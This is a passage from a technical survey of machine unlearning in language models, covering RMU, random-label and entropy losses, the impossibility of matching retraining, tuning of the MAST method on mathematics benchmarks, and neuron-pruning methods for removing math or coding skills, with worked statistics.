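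Maximum-entropy training typically produces gibberish, and it causes wider damage if it goes on too long. *BLADE* (2026) points out that the usual loss keeps adjusting tokens whose distributions are already almost flat, which disturbs representations that other tasks share. It replaces the loss with max(0, τ · log V − H), which is zero once the entropy H reaches a chosen fraction τ of its maximum, log V. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.9, training would stop adjusting a token once its entropy passed 10.6 out of 11.8.

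Mathematics makes the problem worse, because most of the tokens in a worked solution are ordinary English. Training the model toward a flat distribution after "The bakery has" damages its general English, which training on the retain set then has to restore. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* flattens only the highest-scoring candidates at selected tokens. In the example, "84", "eighty" and "82" would become about equally likely while "giraffe" stayed improbable, so the answer would often be wrong but still readable.

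Random labels do something similar for questions with a fixed set of options. The loss is ordinary training on an answer ỹ drawn at random:

L_forget = −E[log p(ỹ|x)]

If the options are 84 and 74, the average loss is −½ log p(84) − ½ log p(74). It is lowest when both probabilities are one half, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore learns to choose between the options at random, and the loss stops falling once it does. This method is harder to use on questions without options, because someone has to supply plausible wrong answers. The typical failure is that the model learns to answer at random only on the questions in the forget set.

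### Disturbing the representations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the inside of the model. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with WMDP. Let h(x) be the representation that the model computes for a token at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) the one that the original model computed. The loss is

L = E_forget[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + λ · E_retain[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

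where ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The target u is a random vector of length one, fixed before training starts, and c stretches it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the same two parts: forget tokens move to c·u, and retain tokens stay close to where the original model put them. An adaptive variant, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes, sets c according to the length of the forget representations.

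This loss does not include "84". After training, the later layers compute the prediction from a vector that has little to do with seven or twelve. The probability of "84" usually falls, but there is no formula for where it goes. In the study by Fan and colleagues, RMU best balanced forgetting and retention among the twelve methods. It kept the pattern of scores closer to the original model's than NPO did and mainly changed the order of the options, but the model's free-form answers could still be nonsense.

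RMU is often criticized for destroying more information than it needs to in the texts it does reach. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that RMU drives the representations of all forget texts to a single point. For a word problem, this erases information about the language, topic and grammar along with the arithmetic. The paper's method is designed to remove only the information in the representation about the next token.

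RMU can also fail to suppress an answer when the question is reworded, as the reversed questions about the Challenger disaster showed. The same can happen with indirect questions, which describe the event without naming it. One RMU model that Peleg and colleagues tested revealed only 4 per cent of the facts when asked directly, but 80 per cent when they counted indirect questions too. RMU apparently changed the model's representations much more for prompts like those in the training data than for others.

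### Whether forgetting spreads to new problems

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Choshen and Andreas ran an early test of how far the forgetting of a skill spreads. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on random labels, using 21 multiple-choice tasks by their count. The tasks included MathQA, science exams, reading comprehension, common sense and entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They reduced the choices for each question to the right answer and one random wrong answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

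For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 questions with correct labels. They then trained it on the same questions with labels drawn at random on every pass through the data, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. The test counted whichever answer had the higher average probability per token as the model's choice. The model did not write out solutions, so for MathQA the test measured something close to a first guess.

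They describe the result with two numbers:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − ½

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½)

The gap is zero when the model only guesses. The ratio is 1 when the model has lost everything above guessing and 0 when it has lost nothing. If guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy and the model scores 55 per cent after forgetting, the gap is 0.05 regardless of its earlier score. If the model had scored 95 per cent after fine-tuning, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, and the forgetting almost succeeded. If it had scored 56 per cent, the ratio is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17, and there was little to forget.

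MathQA accuracy after forgetting was 56 per cent, a gap of 0.06. The ratio depends heavily on the accuracy after fine-tuning, which the paper shows only in a graph. An accuracy of 60 per cent would give a ratio of 0.4, and 80 per cent would give 0.8. The model ended up near chance on MathQA, but this alone is weak evidence that it lost much mathematics.

The tasks differed enormously. The table gives accuracy after forgetting, in per cent, for some of them, including a second run with only 100 training questions:

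| Task | 1,000 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science exams) | 86 | 84 |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 80 | 77 |
| SciQ (science) | 76 | 84 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 69 | 71 |
| MathQA | 56 | 52 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science exams) | 50 | 66 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 50 | 77 |
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 57 |

Training stopped after 100 passes, or earlier if accuracy on the test questions fell below 50 per cent. The scores of exactly 50 therefore partly reflect this stopping rule. The high scores are more informative, because accuracy on those tasks stayed above the cutoff for all 100 passes. On ARC Easy, the model learned to guess on the questions in its forget set but still answered very similar ones correctly.

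Zhang, Choshen and Andreas conclude that the number of examples is not the main explanation, since most tasks had similar results in both runs. The number clearly matters for some tasks, such as BoolQ, where the runs differ by 27 points. MathQA moved four points in the other direction, which could be chance with at most 1,000 test questions. The overall pattern also held when they trained on answers that were always wrong instead of random, and with two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2.

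The most surprising result was that how much the model forgot depended mainly on the task it was tested on, and much less on the task in the forget set. After training on random labels for science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but started guessing on entailment. For many tasks, training on another task's random labels caused more forgetting than training on the task's own.

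This makes a drop in MathQA accuracy hard to interpret. Training on random labels may have damaged the model's general ability to choose between two answers, which would lower MathQA accuracy whatever the forget set contained. A developer can check this by training a second copy of the model on random labels for an unrelated task. If MathQA accuracy falls just as far in that copy, the drop did not depend on using mathematics examples.

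The difficulty of a task did not predict whether the model would forget it, as the two ARC sets show. The model's confidence was a somewhat better predictor, as tasks on which it had only slightly preferred the right answer to the wrong one tended to be easier to remove. However, the paper describes confidence as a weak predictor in its abstract and as no predictor in its conclusion. Forgetting also tended to spread further within a task when the model's representations of the questions were more alike. The word problems in GSM8K may be alike in this sense, but questions from across mathematics, from percentages to proofs, surely aren't. None of these measures predicted which individual questions the model would forget, though it had a modest tendency to forget last what it had learned first. Even where forgetting did spread, linear probes could still recover the right answers from the representations.

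Later experiments suggest that the objective and the forget set matter more than this study alone implies. The coding scores in *Reveal and Release* come from MBPP problems that the model had not trained on, so the large drop under RMU means that forgetting had spread to new programs. Direct preference optimization, the basis for NPO, trains a model to prefer one response to another. It had no effect in the same test. Whether forgetting spreads from the training examples to a whole skill evidently depends on the objective.

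Better training data can also help. Peleg and colleagues used data that suppressed answers to reversed questions, and most of their models then also revealed less when asked indirect questions, which never appeared in training. Across direct and indirect questions, the share of facts still recoverable fell from 28 to 12 per cent under NPO and from 12 to 4 per cent under gradient difference, but only from 80 to 68 per cent under RMU. These facts all concerned one event, and a skill takes far more forms.

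### Why unlearning cannot in general match retraining

The order in which a model originally learned things also affects what unlearning does to it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue against the idea that unlearning should reproduce a model retrained without the forget set. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that guarantee this result, called retrain equivalence. It holds if the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set is at most a tolerance ε.

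The argument applies to local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when they have no retain term. Modern language models are trained in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then mathematics, then safety. Two models trained through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights, and a local method has no information about the order.

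Yu and colleagues prove their theorem for linear regression with more weights than examples, a much simpler system that theorists often use to study neural networks. There are two datasets, A and B, drawn from continuous distributions. In each stage, training finds the weights θ that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

The first part is the squared error on the current dataset, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the weights of the previous stage. One model learns A and then B, and the other learns B and then A. Both then go through identical gradient ascent, with step size η, on the same k forget examples X_U. Each step adds (2η/k) · X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the weights. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the answers y_U, so the difference Δ between the two sets of weights after t steps is

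Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) · X_UᵀX_U

Every step therefore increases the part of the difference that lies in the directions of the forget examples, and the proof shows that such a part exists with probability one. If each step increases it by 10 per cent, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions on a large enough test set also move apart exponentially. The retrained model does not change, so if both unlearned models were within ε of it, the squared distance between them would be at most 4ε. The squared distance eventually exceeds this bound, and from then on at least one of the unlearned models is not within ε of the retrained model.

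The standard still fails if each model gets its own target, retrained in its own order, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging. A better objection is that the theorem guarantees failure only after enough steps, and gradient ascent eventually ruins a model anyway, which is why developers stop early.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested what happens within a single pass over the forget set. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: general instructions, the TOFU authors, GSM8K problems with rewritten step-by-step solutions, and refusals of unsafe requests. The first three stages kept that order, but the refusals could come first, second, third or last. The comparison is fair because leaving out the refusals gives the same retraining recipe in all four cases.

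They then made every model unlearn the refusals. GSM8K was not the target here, and its score shows the collateral effect on mathematics. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy after gradient ascent, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

| Position of the refusals | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Second | −0.01 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
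| Third | −0.18 | +0.19 | −0.23 |
| Last | −0.55 | +0.36 | +0.01 |

The same data and unlearning procedure thus left the smallest of these models with its mathematics either intact or almost gone, depending on the order. The spread was also more than 0.2 in both larger models. Yu and colleagues describe this spread as a difference in how much GSM8K accuracy degrades, although by the table's convention the 13-billion-parameter Llama improved every time. Results also varied with the order for NPO and SimNPO.

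Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. Slower unlearning often went with less damage elsewhere, but a developer can't rely on this. When the refusals came last, the smallest Qwen forgot them least but lost the most mathematical ability. Training was too expensive for Yu and colleagues to repeat the runs with different random seeds for every model, but they did so for the smallest Qwen. The effect of the order on forgetting remained visible in those runs, although the uncertainty grew with further steps.

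Training order also determined whether forgetting spread from one wording to another. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded compliant replies and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. The other compliant wording also became less likely in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first. Mathematics skills may behave the same way, and unlearning one style of solution may remove another style in one model but not in a second model trained on the same material in a different order.

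The theorem doesn't cover methods that use retain data, as most practical recipes for removing a domain do. Yu and colleagues argue that such methods become resource-intensive, because the amount of retain data they need tends to grow with the variety of what the model has to keep, but they don't prove that these methods fail. The result also doesn't rule out removing mathematics in the capability sense, which doesn't require the model to match any particular retrained model on every input. It does mean that a step size and stopping point that worked on one model may ruin another trained on the same data in a different order. Someone who downloads an open model rarely knows the order of its training, so they have to find the right settings by testing them on that model.

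## How strongly to apply the update, worked through on mathematics problems

The strength of the update needs more testing than any other setting. It depends on the number of training steps and on the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* reports enough figures to follow a search for the right strength from start to finish. The experimenters tried to make Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, forget the three MATH categories in the forget set (counting and probability, geometry, and number theory) while keeping its ability on the rest of MATH and on GSM8K. They call their method MAST, for mechanism-aligned selective targeting.

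### The starting model

Before any unlearning, the experimenters trained the model on 2,048 GSM8K problems in two stages, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model learns from its own attempts. It writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization*, 2025), so nobody has to judge the reasoning.

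The version used here, group relative policy optimization, compares the attempts with one another. The model's makers, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give the formula

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r is an attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model tries the bakery problem four times and gets 48 once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four attempts were wrong, none would be better than average and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

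Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new skills. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained with RLVR reason within the limits of their base models. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow what a model can do, while prolonged training can widen it. If RLVR only made this model more reliable at mathematics it could already do, undoing RLVR would leave that ability in place.

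The number of problems solved at each stage was:

| Model | GSM8K (of 256) | MATH, to forget (of 150) | MATH, to keep (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 124 | 34 | 58 |
| After fine-tuning | 191 | 43 | 79 |
| After RLVR | 188 | 45 | 77 |

RLVR raised the score on the forget categories by only two problems, despite the paper's title. Most of the ability to be unlearned was already in the base model or came from fine-tuning.

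### Turning up the learning rate

The experimenters first ran plain gradient ascent on all the weights, with 50 steps at each learning rate:

| Learning rate | GSM8K | MATH, to forget | MATH, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 188 | 45 | 77 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 184 | 42 | 80 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 172 | 22 | 56 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁶ or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest rate had almost no effect. The next rate halved the score on the forget categories, but the model also lost 21 of the 77 problems it should have kept. At 7 × 10⁻⁶ the model collapsed. A developer who looked only at scores on the forget categories would pick one of the ruined models. The damage at 5 × 10⁻⁶ would also have been hard to detect from MMLU, where the model scored 37.6 per cent, compared with 38.1 before unlearning.

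Plotting forgetting against collateral damage, with one point for each strength, gives a trade-off curve. A setting is worth considering only if no other setting causes at least as much forgetting with less damage. The experimenters conclude that when all the weights are updated, no strength causes a useful amount of forgetting with little damage. However, their sweep has a gap between 42 and 22 problems. A run at 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one with fewer steps, might have fallen in that gap.

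The curve also depends on the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text but varied how far biology shared its representations with other subjects. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the best-separated biology had about a quarter of the damage under two unlearning methods, including RMU, but only 1.3 times less damage under the third. A model that learned geometry together with algebra probably starts with a poor trade-off.

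### Why the retain term cancelled the forgetting

With a retain term added, the full update removed almost none of the target ability. The forget score fell from 45 to 44 and GSM8K from 188 to 187, while the kept categories fell more, from 77 to 74.

This is probably because the geometry problems share steps with the problems in the retain term. For example, a geometry problem might ask for the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and one side 4 longer than the other. The solution sets up 2x + 2(x + 4) = 20 and finds x = 3. Gradient ascent on this problem makes every step less likely, including the algebra. The retain term makes the same kind of algebra more likely, and the two gradients cancel where they point in opposite directions. The remaining update suppresses the few steps that only geometry needs, such as adding up the sides. The experimenters say that the retain term preserved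 other abilities at the expense of forgetting, but they did not test whether shared steps were the reason. They also give scores for only one strength, so a higher learning rate or a lower weight on the retain term might have produced more forgetting.

### Updating only some of the weights

MAST leaves most kinds of weights alone and changes only those used for attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has four attention tables. The query and key tables determine which earlier tokens count, and the value and output tables determine what information they pass on. With 28 layers, the model has 112 such tables, or tensors. MAST gives each one the score

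s = ρ · log(1 + ‖Δ‖²) · (1 + |c|)

Here Δ is the change in the table during RLVR, and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The fraction ρ is the share of that sum lying outside the base table's principal directions, which are the directions in which the table stretches its input most. The cosine c measures how closely Δ lines up with the gradient of the loss on the forget set, from 0 for no relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect match. Gradient ascent then updates the 96 tables with the highest scores:

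| Learning rate | GSM8K | MATH, to forget | MATH, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 188 | 41 | 79 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ (selected) | 190 | 37 | 76 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 185 | 37 | 78 |
| 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 182 | 28 | 71 |
| 15 × 10⁻⁶ | 58 | 2 | 12 |

The experimenters compare the selected setting with the full update at the same learning rate. The full update did much more damage, leaving the model solving 20 fewer of the kept problems and 18 fewer GSM8K problems. But it also forgot 23 problems instead of eight and moved the weights about 3.5 times as far, so a comparison at equal forgetting is fairer. Linear interpolation between the full update's two usable settings suggests that, with 37 forget problems still solved, the model would also solve about 74 of the kept MATH problems and 181 GSM8K problems. With 28 still solved, it would solve about 63 and 176. MAST does better in both cases, but only by two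 to nine problems on each test.

It is less clear that the ranking is responsible. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that RLVR changes weights outside the principal directions, while ordinary fine-tuning changes them along those directions. But in the MAST experiment, ρ was 0.9998 for both kinds of training. The overall cosine was only about 0.005. If the individual tables have similar values, the score depends almost entirely on ‖Δ‖², which tends to be larger for larger tables. All the query and output tables were in the top 96, and the 16 rejected tables were all key or value tables, which are smaller in this model.

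The controls don't settle whether MAST's ranking of the tables matters. Updating the 64 lowest-ranked tables left the forget score at 44, which the experimenters take as evidence that rank matters more than the number of tables. But updating only the 32 highest-ranked tables also left it at 44. Random sets of 96 tables forgot about as much as MAST's set and scored 182 to 186 on GSM8K, compared with 190 for MAST's. That difference was statistically significant, but any 96 of the 112 tables must include at least 80 of MAST's choices, so this control replaces at most 16 of them. *LACUNA* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which targeting the weights that seemed to store some knowledge was not what made unlearning succeed. Most of MAST's advantage may come from leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

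### Testing the loss of eight problems

MAST cost the model eight of the 45 forget problems it had solved, and it gained none. McNemar's exact test shows how surprising this would be if unlearning had no real effect. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains in comparing two language models, the test ignores every item on which both models are right or both are wrong. That leaves the items that changed:

b = right before, wrong after = 8

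c = wrong before, right after = 0

If unlearning made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability that all eight are losses is (½)⁸ = 1/256. Eight gains would be just as surprising, so the two-sided test doubles this:

p = 2 × 1/256 = 0.0078

The result is significant only because the test is paired. A test that treated 45 of 150 and 37 of 150 as scores on unrelated sets of problems would give p of about 0.3. The p-value also depends on the number of gains. With ten losses and two gains, the score would still fall by eight, but p would be 0.04.

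A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so it should be reported with an interval. The experimenters drew 10,000 random samples from the test problems, with replacement, and compared the scores before and after unlearning on each sample. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in the forget score runs from 2.0 to 9.3 percentage points, or three to 14 problems. The interval for the kept categories runs from a gain of four points to a loss of five, so the lack of significant damage doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the measured forgetting.

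The p-value also somewhat overstates the evidence, because the setting was picked from at least eight (five learning rates and three other numbers of tables), all scored on the same 150 problems. A cautious correction multiplies p by eight, which gives 0.06. Repeated runs are better evidence that the effect is real. With three random seeds, the model solved 37, 37 and 41 problems afterwards, so its score fell each time. In the last run, though, it fell by only four problems, and even if the model had lost four problems and gained none, the p-value would be 0.125.

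### How much mathematics the model lost

After MAST, the model still solved 37 of its original 45 problems, or 82 per cent. The base model had solved 34 before fine-tuning and RLVR, so MAST did not bring the score down even to that level. The base model is also not close to one never trained on mathematics, since Yang and colleagues trained it on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

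The tests probably also understate the unlearned model's skill. Yang and colleagues report that the same base model scored 49.8 per cent on MATH when the prompt included four worked examples, and 76.8 per cent on GSM8K with eight. The MAST experimenters, who used different problems and grading, measured 26 per cent across their MATH problems and 48 per cent on GSM8K. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a better prompt might also raise the unlearned model's score.

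Some of the lost problems may have been memorised answers. Wu and colleagues gave a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60 per cent of each of 500 problems from MATH. It completed 54.6 per cent of them word for word, but none from a newer test set. They didn't test the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The MAST paper doesn't state whether the 150 test problems were also used for gradient ascent. If they were, the fall to 37 might not extend to new problems in the same categories.

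MAST was less selective on a second small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At its best setting, which used a higher learning rate, MAST lowered the forget score from 41 to 32 and the score on the kept MATH categories from 74 to 57. The two scores fell by about the same proportion, 22 and 23 per cent. Only the GSM8K score rose, from 171 to 176.

The experimenters did not run a relearning test or probe the representations. The MAST results therefore show only a partial fall on the usual test, which is less than even the weakest of the four claims requires.

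### Worked solutions and final answers

Accuracy isn't the only possible measure of forgetting. Some tests instead measure how probable the correct text is under the model. The MAST experimenters did this twice for each forget problem, once for the whole worked solution and once for the short final answer. The average change in log p per token was:

| Update | Worked solution | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
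| MAST | −0.012 | +0.078 |
| All weights | −0.143 | +0.975 |

The full update halved accuracy on these problems, yet it made each token of the correct final answer about 2.7 times as likely on average. Under MAST, the worked solution became less likely for all eight problems the model stopped solving, though the final answer did not become less likely for any of them.

A model can fail this way because it has to write the steps before it reaches the answer. If "7 − 3 = 4" becomes less likely in the bakery problem, the model may start with 7 × 12 instead and never reach 48. When the correct steps are already in the text, it only has to copy the result. Small changes also add up over a long solution: a fall of 0.012 in log-probability per token makes a 200-token solution about ten times less likely.

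A developer who measured only the final answer would think that unlearning had improved the model's mathematics. In other cases, the same measurement could wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone. Wang, Fan and colleagues found in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* that conventional methods could remove a final answer while the model's written reasoning still revealed the information. For mathematics, it is therefore best to score the model's written solutions and use both likelihoods to see where they go wrong.

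### Choosing and reporting a setting

A developer can avoid most of these problems by deciding how much damage is acceptable before looking at any forgetting scores. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) takes this approach. It blends the weights from before and after unlearning until the model's performance on other material is close to its original level, and only then compares forgetting. *GRU* (2025) uses the same technique with explicit limits, such as keeping 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the original performance. For mathematics, the rule could be:

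1. Set a minimum score for every retain test, including one on the domain's nearest neighbours.
2. Try closely spaced strengths, up to the point of collapse, on problems set aside for this purpose.
3. Discard every setting that falls below any minimum, and choose the one that forgets most among the rest.
4. Go no further than the score of a never-trained model, if one exists. Wybitul and colleagues stop soon after this point because they regard further losses as damage to the model.
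5. Test the chosen setting once on new problems, with several random seeds.

The report should give the whole curve, the starting scores, the numbers of problems lost and regained, and an interval for each change.

In the published scores, MAST lowers the forget score to 37 problems under a limit of 95 per cent on both retain tests, and to 28 under a limit of 90 per cent. Updating all the weights gets it no lower than 42, even under a limit of 85 per cent. On Qwen3, the only published MAST setting that meets the 85 per cent limit raised the forget score from 41 to 45, so no setting tried there would pass the rule.

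## Disabling neurons or blocking the domain's questions

Finding the right fine-tuning strength takes many training runs, but some methods need no training. The developer records the model's internal activations on mathematics and on other tasks. The developer then uses the differences to choose which parts of the model to switch off, or to recognise mathematics questions and refuse them.

Most of these methods work on the feed-forward part of each layer, which comes after attention and which MAST left alone. In its simplest form it computes

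output = W_out · σ(W_in · z)

where z is the vector for one token. Multiplying z by the table W_in gives a list of thousands of numbers, and the function σ turns the negative ones into zero or something close to it. Each place in the list is called a neuron, and its value after σ is the neuron's activation. The table W_out then turns the activations back into a vector of the original size.

### Deleting the neurons that code uses most

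Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which gives each neuron the score

score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

Here I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a set of text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method deletes the neurons with the highest scores by zeroing all the weights into and out of them. A neuron that averages 0.6 on programs and 0.2 on other text has a score of 3. A neuron that averages 2.0 on both has a score of 1, so it stays, even though it is more active on programs than the first.

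Pochinkov and Schoots used this score to remove coding from several model families. The forget set was code from GitHub in many programming languages. The retain set was the Pile without its GitHub portion, which leaves a large collection of general text. They deleted 2 per cent of the feed-forward neurons, ran the model again to recompute the scores, and repeated this up to 50 times. Recomputing matters because other neurons sometimes take over the functions of deleted ones.

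The experiment measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. When OPT-6.7B, the largest model of its family in the experiment, lost about 35 per cent of this accuracy on code, it also lost 5 per cent on general text. When it lost about 80 per cent on code, it lost 20 per cent on general text. A developer who wanted to keep 95 per cent of general accuracy would therefore have to stop with about 65 per cent of the coding accuracy remaining.

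The results also depended on how the model was trained. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap Pochinkov and Schoots recorded between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points when they deleted feed-forward neurons and 28.4 when they deleted attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the two figures were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. OPT's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but Pythia's did not. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes neurons more specialised. Python was also harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, so removing geometry while keeping algebra may also be hard.

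Predicting the next token of a program is a different task from writing a program that works. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether pruning removes knowledge of coding principles or only the ability to handle prompts formatted as code, and they leave the question open.

### Weights that matter only for mathematics

A neuron has thousands of weights, and some of them may matter for mathematics while others don't. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, therefore score single weights, in attention as well as in the feed-forward part. For each example, the score is

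s = |w| · ‖x‖

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the input that it multiplies, taken across all the tokens. A weight of 0.02 with an input of size 30 scores 0.6, twice as much as a weight of 0.3 with an input of size 1. The method adds up the scores over 500 mathematics problems and lists the top K per cent of weights in each layer. It makes a second list from a general task, either MMLU or RACE, a test of reading comprehension. It then sets to zero every weight that is on the mathematics list but not on the general one.

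The second list makes the method selective. When Christ and colleagues zeroed every weight on the mathematics list, the models lost their other abilities as well. When they used the second list to filter the first, GSM8K performance still collapsed in all five models they tested, which had 1 to 8 billion weights. Scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as they did after zeroing the same number of random weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the zeroed weights made up 1.51 per cent of the model with MMLU as the general task and 1.84 per cent with RACE.

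The weights that Christ and colleagues chose using GSM8K were also necessary for MATH and MathQA, so the method did not merely pick out the style of GSM8K's word problems. In their printed example, the pruned model's solution to a GSM8K problem is incoherent rather than fluent but wrong, while its answers to general questions remain readable.

K is hard to tune. Christ and colleagues tried eight values for each model, from 0.01 to 15 per cent, and reported the best. In Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K accuracy fell as K rose to about 5 per cent, levelled off, and began to rise again above 10 per cent. The two lists overlap more as they get longer, so the filter leaves in place a larger share of the weights that mathematics needs.

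Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied the method to three models in English, German, French and Hindi. They took more care with the general list, leaving out MMLU's quantitative subjects, such as algebra, statistics and physics. Including those subjects could have put weights used for mathematics on the general list, where the filter would have protected them.

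The weights they found overlapped only partly between languages, mostly in the middle layers. English had the most weights, and in the Llama models its overlap with Hindi was particularly low. A bank that used English problems to locate the weights might therefore leave its assistant able to solve some of the same problems in Hindi.

Shomali and colleagues also zeroed random fractions of the weights they had found. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the fraction, so no small group of weights acts as a switch for mathematics. When they made the weights slightly larger instead, the smallest model solved more problems, mainly because it made fewer arithmetic mistakes, while its reasoning hardly changed. In the bakery problem, these weights may matter more for calculating 4 × 12 correctly than for recognizing that the problem requires multiplication.

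Zeroing about 16,000 weights in Qwen3-4B raised its score on the English GSM8K considerably instead of lowering it. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which accepts a number anywhere in the answer, the score rose only slightly. Pruning had mainly made the model follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt and write shorter solutions, which were less likely to be cut off. Changing weights that have little to do with mathematics can therefore change a GSM8K score.

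### The overlap between mathematics and code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, worked with Qwen models specialised for mathematics or code. They scored each feed-forward neuron by

S = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

where the μs are its average activations on the model's speciality and on other tasks, and σ is its standard deviation over all the prompts. The models were close to failure once they had lost the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, and at about 10 per cent they lost all accuracy on their speciality. Their replies to reading questions and everyday conversation stayed relatively close in meaning to the original ones.

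Siam and colleagues take this as evidence that some neurons are specific to a task. The result doesn't show whether removing mathematics spares coding, because they left code out of the other tasks for the mathematics models, citing earlier work suggesting that the two skills share underlying structures. When the models failed, many of their answers turned into nonsense or endless repetition.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) tested selective pruning on four models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-3-70B, using GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP for coding. Deleting neurons for mathematics worked well, and the models could still write programs. When the aim was to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even after losing only 0.01 per cent of their neurons, which is fewer than 50 in Llama-3-8B.

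Li and colleagues think the likely cause is that mathematics and coding share neurons. They examined two neurons in Gemma-2B that responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, and found that both also responded to numbers. But sharing alone doesn't easily explain why pruning failed in only one direction. Pochinkov and Schoots saw a similar collapse when they used their method to make Llama-2-7B less toxic. The model's MMLU score dropped to zero after two rounds of pruning, each of which deleted 0.5 per cent of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5 per cent of the attention neurons. Deleting attention neurons alone did not cause this. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that their method had deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which the whole model depends on. If a few such neurons happen to score high for code, pruning for code would break the model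 and pruning for mathematics would not.

A developer who prunes neurons should delete them in very small steps and read some of the model's output after each one.

### Shifting a neuron's value instead of deleting it

Deleting a neuron that is used for two skills harms both. Neuron Adjust, one of two methods that Li and colleagues propose, instead changes the neuron's value only when it looks like a value from the skill to be forgotten. The method changes the value before σ is applied, which they call the pre-activation. In most current models, this value controls a gate that sets how much of the neuron's signal passes.

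The developer first runs the model on the forget set and the retain set and records each neuron's mean and standard deviation on both: μ_f and σ_f for the forget set, μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. The method then picks the neurons with the largest difference μ_f − μ_r. Li and colleagues tried the top 0.5, 1.5 and 3 per cent. While the model is answering a question, the method does the following for every value v of a chosen neuron:

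1. Compute p_f and p_r, the heights at v of two bell curves with the recorded means and standard deviations.
2. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, leave v alone.
3. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), replace v with μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f) / σ_f.

The formula in the last step takes v's distance from the forget mean, measured in standard deviations, and places the new value equally far from the retain mean but on the opposite side. Li and colleagues call this reversal an adaptive penalty.

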